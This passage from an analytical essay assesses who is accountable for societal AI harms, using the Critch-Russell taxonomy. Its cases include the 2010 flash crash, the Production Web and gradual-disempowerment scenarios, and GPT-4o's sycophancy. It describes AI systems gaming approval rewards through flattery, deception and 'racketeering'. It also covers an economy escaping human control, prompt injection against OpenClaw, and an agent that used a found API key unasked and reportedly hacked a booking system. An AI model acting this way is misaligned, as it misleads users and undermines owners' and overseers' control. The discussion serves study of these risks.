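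By 2:45:28 p.m. less than 1% of the morning's buy orders remained. The exchange's software automatically paused trading for five seconds, and prices started to recover. The contracts had fallen 5.1% in about thirteen minutes, and they rose 6.4% in the next twenty-three. Some shares took longer to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels.

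Kirilenko and colleagues describe a chain reaction among unrelated trading algorithms and conclude that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it. "There was no one culprit," Chilton (2010) wrote in *Crash Cart*, his statement as a CFTC commissioner the day after the findings came out.

In April 2015, however, police in London arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his bedroom in his parents' house. US prosecutors accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders and cancelling them before anyone can accept them, to mislead other traders about supply and demand. According to the court order described in the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his main technique was to use a program that placed four to six very large sell orders slightly above the best price on offer and moved them whenever the market moved,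 so that almost nobody bought from him. Other traders saw what looked like heavy selling, and the price fell.

On the day of the crash, Sarao's program modified its orders more than 81,000 times. These orders made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders in the E-Mini market. Sarao admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders, and the court ordered him to pay more than $38 million. He also pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*, he made at least $12.8 million from his scheme between 2009 and 2014.

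In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that prosecutors had asked for leniency because he confessed at once, helped them with other cases and had a diagnosis of Asperger's syndrome. The light sentence therefore doesn't show that the judge thought he had little to do with the crash.

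Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) dispute the government's view of how much Sarao mattered. In *The Flash Crash*, they studied that day's trading by the millisecond. Fortune (2016) quotes their conclusion that it was "highly unlikely" that his orders could have caused the crash, or that the crash was a foreseeable result of them. The timing gives them some support, since Sarao's program cancelled its orders at 2:40 p.m. New York time, about five minutes before the market reached its lowest point. But the program had been running for hours by then and may already have helped to drive buyers away.

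Chilton's statement is still defensible, because Sarao admitted only to contributing to the crash. But the official account named no wrongdoer for more than four years, even though there was one. This supports Nissenbaum's advice to start by presuming that somebody is accountable. The crash still belongs in Type 1, because Sarao had no part in making the other programs involved. If he had been the only cause, it would probably belong in Type 2 (bigger than expected), because he made his money from small, repeated price movements and had no obvious reason to expect a crash.

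### Self-Fulfilling Pessimism and the Production Web

The flash crash lasted about half an hour. Critch and Russell use two fictional stories to show how a similar lack of control might do lasting damage. In "Self-Fulfilling Pessimism", the harm builds up through a loop:

1. Scientists release a free program that answers questions about a person using public or purchasable data, such as social media posts and shopping records.
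2. Employers use it to reject applicants who seem likely to face arrest within a year. Regulators and courts try to stop them but struggle to make a case against the use of public information.
3. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, and more of them steal to meet their basic needs.
4. Police use the same program to decide whom to investigate. Because unemployment predicts theft, they arrest more unemployed people.
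5. News of the arrests reaches social media, which feeds the program, and the people arrested find it even harder to get a job.

An audit that checked only whether the predictions came true might find nothing wrong, because employers and police help to make them come true.

The story is an awkward fit for Type 1. The tree's first question is about who *created* the technology, and the scientists might well count as a unified group. The harm would then be Type 2 or Type 3, depending on what they expected. But Critch and Russell also mention the technology's *use* when they describe Type 1, and thousands of employers and police forces use it. The story belongs in Type 1 only if use counts as well as creation. Many harms from freely available AI models would raise the same problem.

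"The Production Web" is about the whole economy. Researchers publish a new planning algorithm, and competing companies build it into management software. Managers find that the software can do nearly all their work, including supervising staff. Another program automates engineering and improves the management software. Companies that keep human workers can't match the prices of those that don't, and almost all of them eventually automate or close.

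For a long time this goes well. Goods become cheaper, living standards rise in almost every country, and most workers who lose their jobs receive generous payments. Meanwhile, automated companies in mining, construction, energy, transport and manufacturing find it fastest to deal with one another. Together they can produce everything they need without human help. Each pursues a vague mixture of profit, size and status that its software learned by imitating human executives.

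The harm begins so gradually that no one can say when. Governments can't follow how the companies produce so much, because there is no paper trail that a human can read. Board members can't tell whether their own companies still serve people or merely keep them content. By the time everyone agrees there is a problem, people depend on the companies for their basic needs and can't safely shut them down. The companies keep using up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen. Humanity then has to choose between a shutdown that might cause famine and a war it might lose.

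Critch and Russell support the story by comparing it to the oil industry, which people built but governments now find very difficult to shut down or even regulate, partly because oil companies have interfered with regulation. The comparison is only partly useful, because oil companies have owners and executives whom a court can summon, and a great many people still work for them. The Production Web's companies have boards too, but those boards no longer understand or control what the companies do.

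### Processes that don't depend on who carries them out

Critch first published the story in 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A robust agent-agnostic process is one that tends to continue no matter which people or machines carry out its steps. He compares it to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one of them, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people can lead at different times without changing where the group ends up. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind.

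Critch tells the Production Web story three times, with different details, to show that it is such a process. AI replaces managers first in one version and engineers first in another. In the third, banks automate themselves to keep up with the companies, and regulators demand detailed reports. But countries with strict rules lose business to countries with lax ones, so they relax their rules. All three versions end in human extinction. Critch attributes this to competitive pressure, which works as a control loop because whenever a company slows down to keep humans involved, it loses ground to others that don't.

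This changes which remedies look promising. Someone who focuses on the individual companies would try to give each company's AI a strong preference against harming humanity, while someone who focuses on the process would try to reduce competition between the companies or set up ways for them to cooperate more. Critch thinks both approaches are valuable and arguably necessary.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in a comment on the post. He didn't see why the owners of companies would end up with nothing if each company's AI were aligned, meaning that it really tried to do what that company's owners wanted. Competition might force companies to produce and invest a great deal, but it would not determine what happened to the proceeds. An aligned automated chief executive would presumably warn the board that disaster was coming. If food and oxygen were running out, it would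 put as much effort into securing them as into building factories.

Christiano also argued that looking after people would cost too little to put a company out of business. Suppose the average saver reinvests 99% of income and one group reinvests only 95%, spending the rest on human needs. He estimated that the group's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. Simple compounding with equal returns gives a smaller loss, which strengthens his argument. The group's wealth would grow by a factor of about 10,000^(0.95/0.99), or 6,900, so it would lose only about a third of its share.

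Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. He described company boards that at first meet regularly with their automated chief executives to correct their course. The meetings slow the company down, so each board tells its AI to act without them, even if the AI warns that its decisions will drift from what the board wants. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they can't reach an agreement. Critch locates the failure in the bargaining between companies more than in any one company's software.

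Christiano was not persuaded. He thought it a clear case of misalignment if an AI keeps a board happy from day to day while moving further from what the board really wants. Another commenter added that a few powerful governments could force a slowdown, and that honest AI advisers would give them strong reasons to do so. Critch still put the chance that a race of this kind would cause human extinction this century at 10% or more, compared with at most about 3% for a takeover by a single power, though he gave no calculation for either figure.

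The objection is strong against the story as Critch wrote it, because software that pursues goals copied from past executives, against its owners' interests, is misaligned in the ordinary sense. It is weaker against the idea that competition could lead boards to accept such software knowingly. The disagreement also affects who is accountable. On Christiano's view, each board that gave up its meetings made a bad decision and can be held accountable for it. On Critch's view, a board that kept its meetings would have lost its business to a less careful company. Thompson refused to accept that excuse, and it might not clear the boards even if it is true.

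### Gradual disempowerment

Christiano's objection was mainly about owners, but most people live on wages. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes wages central to a broader argument that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI system attempting a takeover. David Krueger, who wrote ARCHES with Critch, is a co-author.

Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But they believe that much of the steering happens unnoticed, because the systems depend on human work and thought. A customer can buy coffee because thousands of people find it worthwhile to produce, and the customer has money because someone else needs the customer's work. In the United States, about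 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy.

If AI can do almost all work better and more cheaply, most income no longer goes to workers. Companies then have less reason to make what people want. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Strikes put little pressure on an employer that can replace every striker. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.

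Each of these changes makes the others harder to resist. Voters might want to protect human jobs, for instance, but companies that profit from automation can spend part of their growing wealth on lobbying and shaping public opinion. In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable but lose their influence over how the economy develops; in the worse one, they can't afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

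Christiano pointed out that taxes already move a good deal of money from people who save heavily to people who don't. Redistribution could replace lost wages, but people without jobs would then depend on a government that no longer needed them, which is what worries Kulveit and colleagues.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička criticized such scenarios in *Why do we need social singularity?*, published in August 2026. He mainly objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe changes that reinforce one another but give little room to reactions that would slow them down. In his view, they present the public as onlookers. He thinks history makes such passivity unlikely, citing the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the Hollywood writers who went on strike over AI in 2023. He also suggests that skilled professionals may be better at organizing than earlier generations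 of displaced workers.

He also doubts that AI will spread evenly. He expects the European Union, China and the United States to take different paths because their laws and institutions are very different. Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, describe a global and permanent disempowerment. He proposes the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society that people cause because they expect advanced AI to arrive. The break could come before the technology and redirect or even prevent it.

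Jedlička accepts that some paths may end in disempowerment, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted them. He also admits that the machine-breakers often had only a short-lived effect. This weakens his case, because the looms spread even in an economy that still needed workers, and Kulveit and colleagues describe one that doesn't. They also consider resistance, in their point about strikes. Jedlička's critique gives better reason to doubt that the slide would be smooth and worldwide than to think people would stop it.

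It also matters for Type 1, though he does not discuss this. He expects AI to produce organized camps, including people whose living depends on the industry and people who want to halt it. The longer and more openly people fight over a harm, the harder it is to claim that no one in particular chose it. If a government crushed the protesters, or an industry group paid to defeat a safety law, investigators would have particular people to hold accountable.

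### Watching the whole system

The remedy for flash crashes was fairly simple. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend short automatic pauses in trading when buy and sell orders become badly unbalanced, followed by an orderly reopening. They prefer this to taxes or fees on fast traders, who would pass the cost on to other investors. Chilton also called for "circuit breakers" and other time-outs. A pause works even if nobody knows who started the trouble. But it requires an exchange that can see every order and halt them all at once, and nothing comparable exists for companies that deal with one another directly across the whole economy.

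Critch and Russell's main proposal would partly fill that gap. They argue that inspecting companies one at a time isn't enough, because every company might pass while their combined activity does harm. They want one or more institutions to watch how computing and communications systems interact around the world. Among other things, these institutions would check whether people could still shut the system down or redirect it. Critch and Russell leave open whether the information should go to the public, government agencies, an international organization or a professional body.

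Critch and Russell would also regulate algorithms the way governments regulate food and drugs. They compare the problem to lead in food. The amount in any one meal may be too small to notice, but it builds up and damages people's mental health, so an agency has to test for it. Regulators could begin with computing power, which is easier to measure than harm. Critch and Russell cite a 2023 proposal by Jason Matheny, the head of the research organization RAND, to make companies report large AI computing clusters, such as those with more than 1,000 AI chips. They warn that if only a few places adopt rules, harmful algorithms may simply run elsewhere.

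Critch and Russell acknowledge a large technical gap in the proposal. Nobody yet knows how to model the combined behaviour of thousands of AI systems and companies well enough to spot danger. They call for a new discipline that would draw on engineering, economics, law and political theory. Critch also suggests reducing competition to a tolerable level, but he says more work is needed to establish what that level would be.

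In later work, Thompson proposes a way to keep individuals accountable when a disaster comes from how an organization is set up. He would appoint particular people to monitor its structure and to make or recommend changes. If they fail, it is clear whom to blame, even when many people caused the disaster itself. He wants these overseers to be independent and well informed, but admits that the two aims conflict, because the best information often comes from friends inside the organization.

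Thompson also warns against inquiries that avoid naming anyone. The commission on the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 chose not to assign individual blame, and one of its leaders later explained that a list of culprits would have torn the commission apart. Thompson thinks this choice made its findings less useful, because investigators need to identify personal mistakes before they can tell which faults are structural.

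Thompson wrote about single organizations, but the idea also applies to the kind of institution Critch and Russell want. Its named officials could answer for failing to notice a dangerous pattern, or for noticing it and keeping quiet, though not for everything that thousands of companies did.

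## Are makers at fault when harm is bigger or worse than they expected?

Types 2 (bigger than expected) and 3 (worse than expected) of the Critch-Russell tree cover harm that an identifiable maker did not see coming. A rough formula shows the difference between them. If a technology reaches N people and benefits each of them by v on average, its total effect is

N × v

where v is negative if the technology does people harm. A Type 2 maker is wrong about the size of the effect, usually because N turns out much larger than planned. A Type 3 maker expects a large N but is wrong about whether v is positive. A Type 2 maker may be wrong about v as well, but the tree doesn't ask.

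### How a small project does large harm

Critch and Russell illustrate Type 2 with two invented stories. In the "Hate Speech Leak", a social media company wants software that detects hate speech. To test it, researchers train a text generator to write large amounts of artificial hate speech, and the generator proves inventive. The detector works well, but the test material accidentally leaks onto the internet, where people who want to stir up hatred reuse it as "scientifically proven insults".

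In the "Indulging Advice Bot" example, developers make a chatbot that talks to people about stress. During a six-month trial, users say it helps them a lot, and they almost never regret using it. The developers then release a free, downloadable version that runs offline, and more than half of people in their twenties come to use it regularly. The chatbot often advises them to get some distance from whatever is causing their stress, and many start to think about leaving college or quitting their jobs. Such thoughts would usually pass, but their friends have had the same advice and are thinking the same thing. Whole groups leave together, which harms education and raises unemployment.

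The hate-speech researchers knew their material was nasty but wrongly assumed it would stay inside the company. The chatbot's developers had good evidence that it helped people, but their trial could not have revealed the problem because they hadn't recruited groups of friends.

Critch and Russell propose that AI systems should have "scope sensitivity", which means behaving differently, and usually more cautiously, depending on how many copies are running and where. For example, a chatbot might persuade one person to take a relaxing lunchtime walk in Central Park, but if a million copies each persuaded someone to do the same, the park would be overcrowded.

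Suppose each visitor's benefit is 1 − n/100,000, where n is the number of visitors. With a thousand visitors, each gets 0.99, almost as much as a person walking alone. With 100,000 visitors the benefit is zero, and with a million it is −9 each. A trial with a thousand users would look like a success. Because v depends on N in this example, a maker can be wrong about whether a product does good just by underestimating its popularity. The line between Types 2 and 3 is therefore less sharp than it looks in the tree.

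To be scope-sensitive, each copy needs a rough count of the others. That requires some communication between the copies, perhaps through human overseers who limit the size of a trial. The chatbot in Critch and Russell's story runs offline, so nobody could count the copies or correct them once the harm became clear.

Critch and Russell (2023) also suggest building systems that avoid large effects on things outside their purpose, such as the unemployment rate. A system could predict those effects from its own model of the world, or a trusted outside body could measure them and send the system a signal. At the time, researchers had barely tried such methods in the real world and had not applied them to language systems.

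### Small rates and large numbers

Scale also matters when the risk to each user stays the same. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, applied these rates to 900 million weekly users and 20 billion weekly messages:

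900,000,000 × 0.0007 = 630,000 people

20,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 2,000,000 messages

A developer who tried out a chatbot on a thousand people would have roughly an even chance of seeing no such user at all.

Hilbert states the estimate more strongly than OpenAI does, because he leaves out the words "possible signs". The 630,000 are people whose messages looked worrying, and nobody has diagnosed them. OpenAI warns that a system for finding rare cases has to tolerate some false alarms. If 3 users in 10,000 were in crisis, and the system caught 80% of them but also flagged 1 in 2,000 of everyone else, it would flag about 0.07% of users, and about two-thirds of those would be false alarms.

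The figure also doesn't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's symptoms. Psychosis and mania occur in every population, and people may turn to a chatbot because they are already unwell. To measure ChatGPT's effect, researchers would need to know how many of these people would have had symptoms without it. But even if ChatGPT caused or worsened only 1% of the 630,000 cases, that would be 6,300 people.

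Hilbert also cites a finding that ChatGPT endorsed delusions in 30% of its messages to users who endorsed them in 15% of their own. This is closer to evidence of cause, although it doesn't show how those users would have fared without a chatbot.

### OpenClaw

In early 2026, a program called OpenClaw outgrew its author's plans. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, had started it the previous November, when he spent an hour connecting WhatsApp to an AI coding tool so that he could send his computer instructions from his phone. It became a free program that lets an AI model manage email, run commands and control a web browser for its user.

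In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*, Steinberger says he built the program because he was annoyed that it didn't exist, and wanted it to be fun and weird. When he first put his own agent in a public chat group, it had "no security", because he hadn't yet built a sandbox, which limits what a program can access. He had only told the agent to listen to nobody but him. He also says he hardly planned for agents to modify their own software, which they turned out to do easily.

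By early February, OpenClaw had more than 145,000 stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and star projects they like. It had also drawn two million visitors in one week, according to Roytburg's *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?* (2026). Steinberger was so exhausted that he nearly deleted it. In March, Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them not to install it on office devices, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026). By May, it had more than 360,000 stars, the sixth most of any project on GitHub, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026).

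OpenClaw's security problems grew along with it. Attackers can hide instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads, which is called prompt injection. Users can also give the agent more access than they realize. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Goldman (2026), in *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents*, that more access makes such agents both more interesting and more dangerous. *ASTELD* (2026) reports about 500,000 copies that were reachable from the internet. More than 30,000 had material security risks, and attackers could directly exploit more than 15,000 by known methods.

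Steinberger's original expectations fit Type 2, but the harm so far does not, because the tree applies only to harm on a societal scale. An exposed computer is only an opportunity for harm, and some of the reported incidents are very small. In August, for example, an OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system and removed someone from a waiting list (Bonk, 2026, *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*).

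Steinberger's expectations also changed. He recalls that in January, as the project gained speed, he "felt the storm coming" and worked long hours to improve the program. From then on, he could hardly have expected its impact to be minor. If a later version did serious damage, the case would probably no longer be Type 2. The same difficulty arises with the makers of Mirai, though unlike Steinberger they meant harm.

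### When approval becomes the goal

The earlier example of a chatbot that made its users distrustful came from "Cynical Email Helper", Critch and Russell's main story for Type 3. In the story, a company with more than a billion users offers a tool that drafts email replies and privately explains each draft. If Julia invites the user to a party, the tool might suggest asking to arrive late and add that the user need not mention earlier plans with Kevin, because Julia might be jealous or offended.

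The company trains the tool to improve by counting every draft that the user sends as a success. The harm develops in steps:

1. The tool gives various explanations, some of them calm and some worrying.
2. Users send the draft slightly more often after a worrying explanation, because they feel the tool is helping them through a tricky situation.
3. Training makes the tool more likely to repeat whatever led users to send the draft.
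4. Worrying explanations become more common, and users become more anxious, more secretive and easier to offend.

A little algebra shows why the training doesn't correct itself. Suppose users send 60% of drafts that come with a calm explanation and 70% of those that come with a worrying one. If a fraction p of the explanations are worrying, the success rate is

0.6(1 − p) + 0.7p = 0.6 + 0.1p

which is highest when p = 1 and every explanation is worrying. The users' well-being doesn't appear in the formula. In the story, it takes years for everyone to notice the pattern, and the makers then wish they had asked users how they felt about their email.

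"The Corrupt Mediator" applies the same fault to governments. A company sells software that helps neighbouring states negotiate laws and treaties, and trains it to increase its own use. The software keeps settling small disputes, which pleases the staff involved, but it also makes the agreements so complicated that governments can't handle foreign affairs without it. International trade slowly declines and wars become more frequent.

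Critch and Russell describe "racketeering", in which an AI system creates new problems that make people rely on it more. They also warn of deception, in which a system trained only on users' approval learns to seem more helpful than it is. Either can happen without the makers intending harm, if they reward something that usually accompanies benefit, such as frequent use, instead of the benefit itself.

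The same mistake has happened in medicine. Hilbert describes a US algorithm for deciding which patients should get extra care, one of a class of tools that affect roughly 200 million people a year. Its designers used past healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need, which biased access to care against Black patients.

One partial remedy is an assistance game, in which the AI system's objective is to serve a person's preferences, but it starts out unsure what they are and learns about them from the person's behaviour. Deceiving the person would then be a poor strategy because it would make the system's information about those preferences less reliable. Critch and Russell admit that this doesn't solve the problem if the technology changes the preferences themselves. After a few years with the email helper, for example, users might sincerely prefer secretive replies.

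### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

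OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account. During training, a model answers prompts, and OpenAI scores the answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

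An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while users' ratings score them at 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings have a weight of w and the main signal has a weight of 1 − w, the total scores are

honest answer: 0.8 − 0.2w

flattering answer: 0.6 + 0.3w

The flattering answer wins when the weight w is above 0.4. Raising w from 0.3 by either 0.08 or 0.07 would leave the honest answer ahead. Making both changes would raise w to 0.45 and put the flattering answer ahead, even though each change passed when tested alone.

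Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. But some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, although the company's written principles for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. Managers weighed the good results against the testers' vague unease and decided to launch.

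By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call". It promised to test for sycophancy, to let some users try new models earlier, and to block a launch over bad behaviour even if its measurements looked good. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests. It estimated that its latest model's answers fell short of its standards 65% to 80% less often across several mental health topics. Clinicians who judged such answers agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, so the standard is somewhat uncertain. In 2026 OpenAI reported new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health.

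OpenAI expected ChatGPT to have a major impact, so this looks like Type 3. But the company wrote that it had expected the update to be "fairly subtle", so it didn't announce the update in advance. The update would be Type 2 if judged as a technology in its own right. The tree has no rule for choosing between a product and the latest change to it. It is also unclear whether a few days of flattery did harm on a societal scale, although with 500 million users it could have.

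### What the makers should have expected

The tree sorts harm by what the AI's makers actually expected. Negligence depends on what a reasonable maker in the same position would have expected, and on whether the maker took reasonable care. The two approaches treat the GPT-4o update differently. OpenAI's managers apparently believed the update was an improvement, so the tree puts any resulting harm in Type 3. The harm would still be Type 3 if no tester had noticed anything odd, or if the company had not tested the update at all.

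In a negligence case, a claimant could point out that OpenAI had discussed sycophancy, had no launch test for it, and launched the update even though its own experts felt uneasy. OpenAI could answer that the unease was vague, that every measurement it had was encouraging, and that it reversed the update within days. The risk seems to have been foreseeable, since staff had foreseen it. It is harder to say whether launching was careless. OpenAI's later regret doesn't settle that question, because a reasonable decision can still turn out badly. A claimant would also have to prove that the update caused an injury. That problem may arise in the mental health lawsuits over ChatGPT that a California court has joined into one proceeding.

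One well-known test of reasonable care comes from a 1947 opinion by the American judge Learned Hand. A party is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden B is less than the probability of harm P multiplied by the size of the loss L:

B < P × L

Suppose a sycophancy test costs $1 million, there is a 10% chance of a fault, and the fault would cost each user 10 cents on average. For a product with a thousand users, the expected harm (P × L) is $10, and nobody would demand the test. For a product with 500 million users, it is $5 million, and skipping the test looks negligent.

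A maker's duty therefore grows with the number of users it should expect, which matters most for Type 2. Steinberger had little reason to build a sandbox for a program that only he used. He had much more reason once he put it in a public chat group, and more still when hundreds of thousands of people were following the project. The Advice Bot's developers are harder to judge. They could reasonably have expected a modest number of users, but they released the bot in a way they could never undo, and a careful developer might have planned for the small chance that it would become hugely popular.

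The tree is lenient toward makers who underestimate risk. A maker who investigated thoroughly and one who never thought about danger both belong in Type 3 if neither expected a substantial risk, and a maker who deliberately avoided finding out may claim to belong there too. Grouping them makes some sense in a scheme meant to reveal risks, since better testing might have helped any of them. But being in Type 3 doesn't show that a maker is innocent. Someone who wanted to assign blame would also have to ask whether the maker should have known about the risk.

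### Can anyone foresee what a trained system will do?

Developers of machine learning systems can object that the question is unfair. They choose a goal and the training data, but the training process determines the system's behaviour, and nobody can check how it responds to every possible input. Hilbert notes that even GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, could receive about 10^640,000 different inputs.

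Hilbert argues that developers can be liable for an output no one specifically foresaw, and that it is enough if their choices made that category of harm a foreseeable risk. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an astronomical number of sides. The developers don't choose which side comes up, but they shape how likely each one is. In Hilbert's view, they are therefore responsible for what they knew, or should have known, about the rare bad results, and for warning people or finding a safer design.

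The comparison works well for large numbers. If 900 million people each rolled an ordinary die five times, about 694,000 of them would get the same number every time. The die's manufacturer couldn't name any of these people in advance but could predict the total quite accurately.

However, the manufacturer knows the odds because the die is symmetrical, whereas nobody knows the odds for a new AI model until people have used it. A small trial can easily miss a rare problem. Hilbert's test also depends on how broadly courts describe the category. "Harm to users" is foreseeable for almost any product, while "groups of friends will drop out of college together" is not. Very broad categories would make negligence close to strict liability, and very narrow ones would mean almost no developer was ever at fault.

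An early surprise with OpenClaw suggests a sensible middle level. Steinberger sent his agent a voice message, which he had never programmed it to handle. The agent worked out the file type, converted the file, found a password-like key for OpenAI's services on his computer, and used it to get the recording transcribed. Steinberger couldn't have predicted those steps, but from then on he knew that the agent might use any key it found in ways nobody had asked for. A later harm of that kind would have been foreseeable, even if its details were new.

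By this standard, the makers in the four invented stories are not equally at fault. The hate-speech researchers should have considered the risk of a leak, because companies know that sensitive files leak. The makers of the email helper and the mediator rewarded use without measuring benefit, and a reasonable developer would expect that to go wrong in some way. The Advice Bot's developers have the best excuse, because the harm came from friends influencing one another and the advice had seemed helpful to each person separately.

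A reasonable developer should also foresee more harms as knowledge of them spreads. Critch and Russell described deception and racketeering in 2023, and OpenAI published its account of the GPT-4o update in May 2025. A company that now trains a chatbot on users' ratings without testing it for flattery would find it hard to argue that the result was unexpected.

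## What separates willful indifference from an honest mistake?

Willful indifference, Type 4 of the Critch-Russell tree, differs from an honest mistake because the creators expect their technology to pose a substantial risk to society and go ahead anyway. They don't want to hurt anyone, but the harm is a side effect of something they do want, usually profit or influence. Critch and Russell list pollution, mental illness, misinformation and injustice among the possible results.

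### Between knowledge and recklessness

Type 4 covers two levels of culpability, knowledge and recklessness. If the managers of the chatbot company were practically certain that its advice would make users distrustful, they acted with knowledge. If they thought there was a one-in-five chance and launched anyway to beat a competitor, they were reckless. The tree doesn't separate the two cases, because the relevant question is only whether the creators expected a substantial risk.

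Whether the risk was justified also matters in law, but the tree leaves that question out. Suppose a vaccine causes a serious reaction in one recipient per million, and 500 million people take it. The maker should expect about 500 serious reactions and can be practically certain of at least some. If that counts as a substantial risk to society, the vaccine belongs in Type 4, even if it saves a million lives. Yet hardly anyone would call its maker indifferent. The chatbot company looks bad because its managers knew of the harm, did nothing to reduce it or warn anyone, and took the profits while the users suffered.

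An honest mistake can become willful indifference even if the product stays the same. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days of noticing the problem. If it had kept that version running for a year because users liked it, the mistake would have become willful indifference, probably when a convincing warning reached someone with the power to act on it. Investigators therefore need to know who received which warning, when, and what they did next.

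### A company that never finds out

Critch and Russell illustrate Type 4 with a story called "Harmful A/B Testing". A/B testing means showing different versions of a product to different users and keeping the version that does better. In the story, a company called X-corp automates this process and sets it to expand the number of users. The events unfold as follows:

1. The system discovers that X-corp gains users when existing users create problems for one another that only X-corp's tools can solve.
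2. The company grows quickly and makes a lot of money.
3. Some employees complain that nobody is properly checking whether the process benefits users, but it never seems a convenient time to change a profitable strategy.
4. One employee gets an outside non-profit organization to audit the company's use of AI.
5. The auditors can't make sense of the testing system and find no conclusive evidence of wrongdoing. No regulation requires X-corp to make the system understandable, and opponents of the audit argue that no technology could.
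6. X-corp carries on, and so does the harm.

Profit explains why X-corp's managers don't want to stop, but the makers of the cynical email helper had the same motive and made an honest mistake. X-corp's case goes beyond an honest mistake once the complaint gives its managers a reason to suspect harm. Opacity lets them continue. Critch and Russell think a profitable company is unlikely to reform unless it faces some chance of exposure or outside intervention, and the failed audit removes that chance.

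The main proposed remedy is a rule requiring companies with many users to record how they affect those users' well-being and to undergo continuing outside examination, as food and drug companies do. Another is to build AI systems that people can interpret, so that indifferent creators can't "look the other way".

The auditors may have given up too soon. Hilbert points out that every machine learning system starts from an objective that a human chose. X-corp's objective was more users, and anyone can see that this leaves out whether users are better off, even without understanding the system's parameters. X-corp also runs experiments constantly. It could survey the users who saw each version and compare their answers, which would reveal much of the harm even if nobody understood how the system worked.

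The story fits its category less neatly than it seems to, because the employees tell the managers only that nobody has checked whether X-corp is harming people. If the managers never form a view about the risk, they don't "expect" it, and the third impact question in the tree puts the case back in Type 3.

### The incentive not to look

Any scheme that sorts harm by what makers expected has a serious weakness. A firm that tests its product, finds a danger and launches anyway is willfully indifferent, while a firm that launches the same product untested can say it made a mistake.

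A simple example shows how strong the incentive can be. Suppose a firm thinks there is a 20% chance that its product has a serious flaw. A test that would find the flaw costs $1 million, and fixing it would cost $30 million. A flawed product would do its users $100 million of harm. If firms pay only for harm they believed likely, a firm that doesn't test pays nothing. A firm that tests, and fixes any flaw it finds, should expect to pay

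$1 million + 0.2 × $30 million = $7 million

It saves money by staying ignorant, although its users then face an expected loss of 0.2 × $100 million, or $20 million.

In theory, negligence law solves this problem. A careful firm would spend $7 million on a test to prevent an expected loss of $20 million, so a firm that skipped the test would owe its users the full cost of the harm. But many victims never sue, and those who do have to prove that the product injured them. If the firm expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm, it will skip the test, because skipping it costs $2 million on average and running it costs $7 million.

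Forcing the firm to test wouldn't be enough either. Once it found the flaw, it would expect to pay $10 million if it launched and $30 million if it fixed the product, so it would launch anyway, out of indifference rather than ignorance. Someone also has to make launching more expensive, for instance by publishing the result, awarding punitive damages or banning the sale.

### Willful blindness

Criminal courts have long dealt with people who avoid finding out. In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), a man had driven a car into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment. He had seen the compartment but said he didn't know what was in it. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction because someone who deliberately stays ignorant of a fact can be as much to blame as someone who knows it. Lawyers call this willful blindness. Under a similar rule in the Model Penal Code,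 a person counts as knowing a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it exists, unless they believe that it doesn't.

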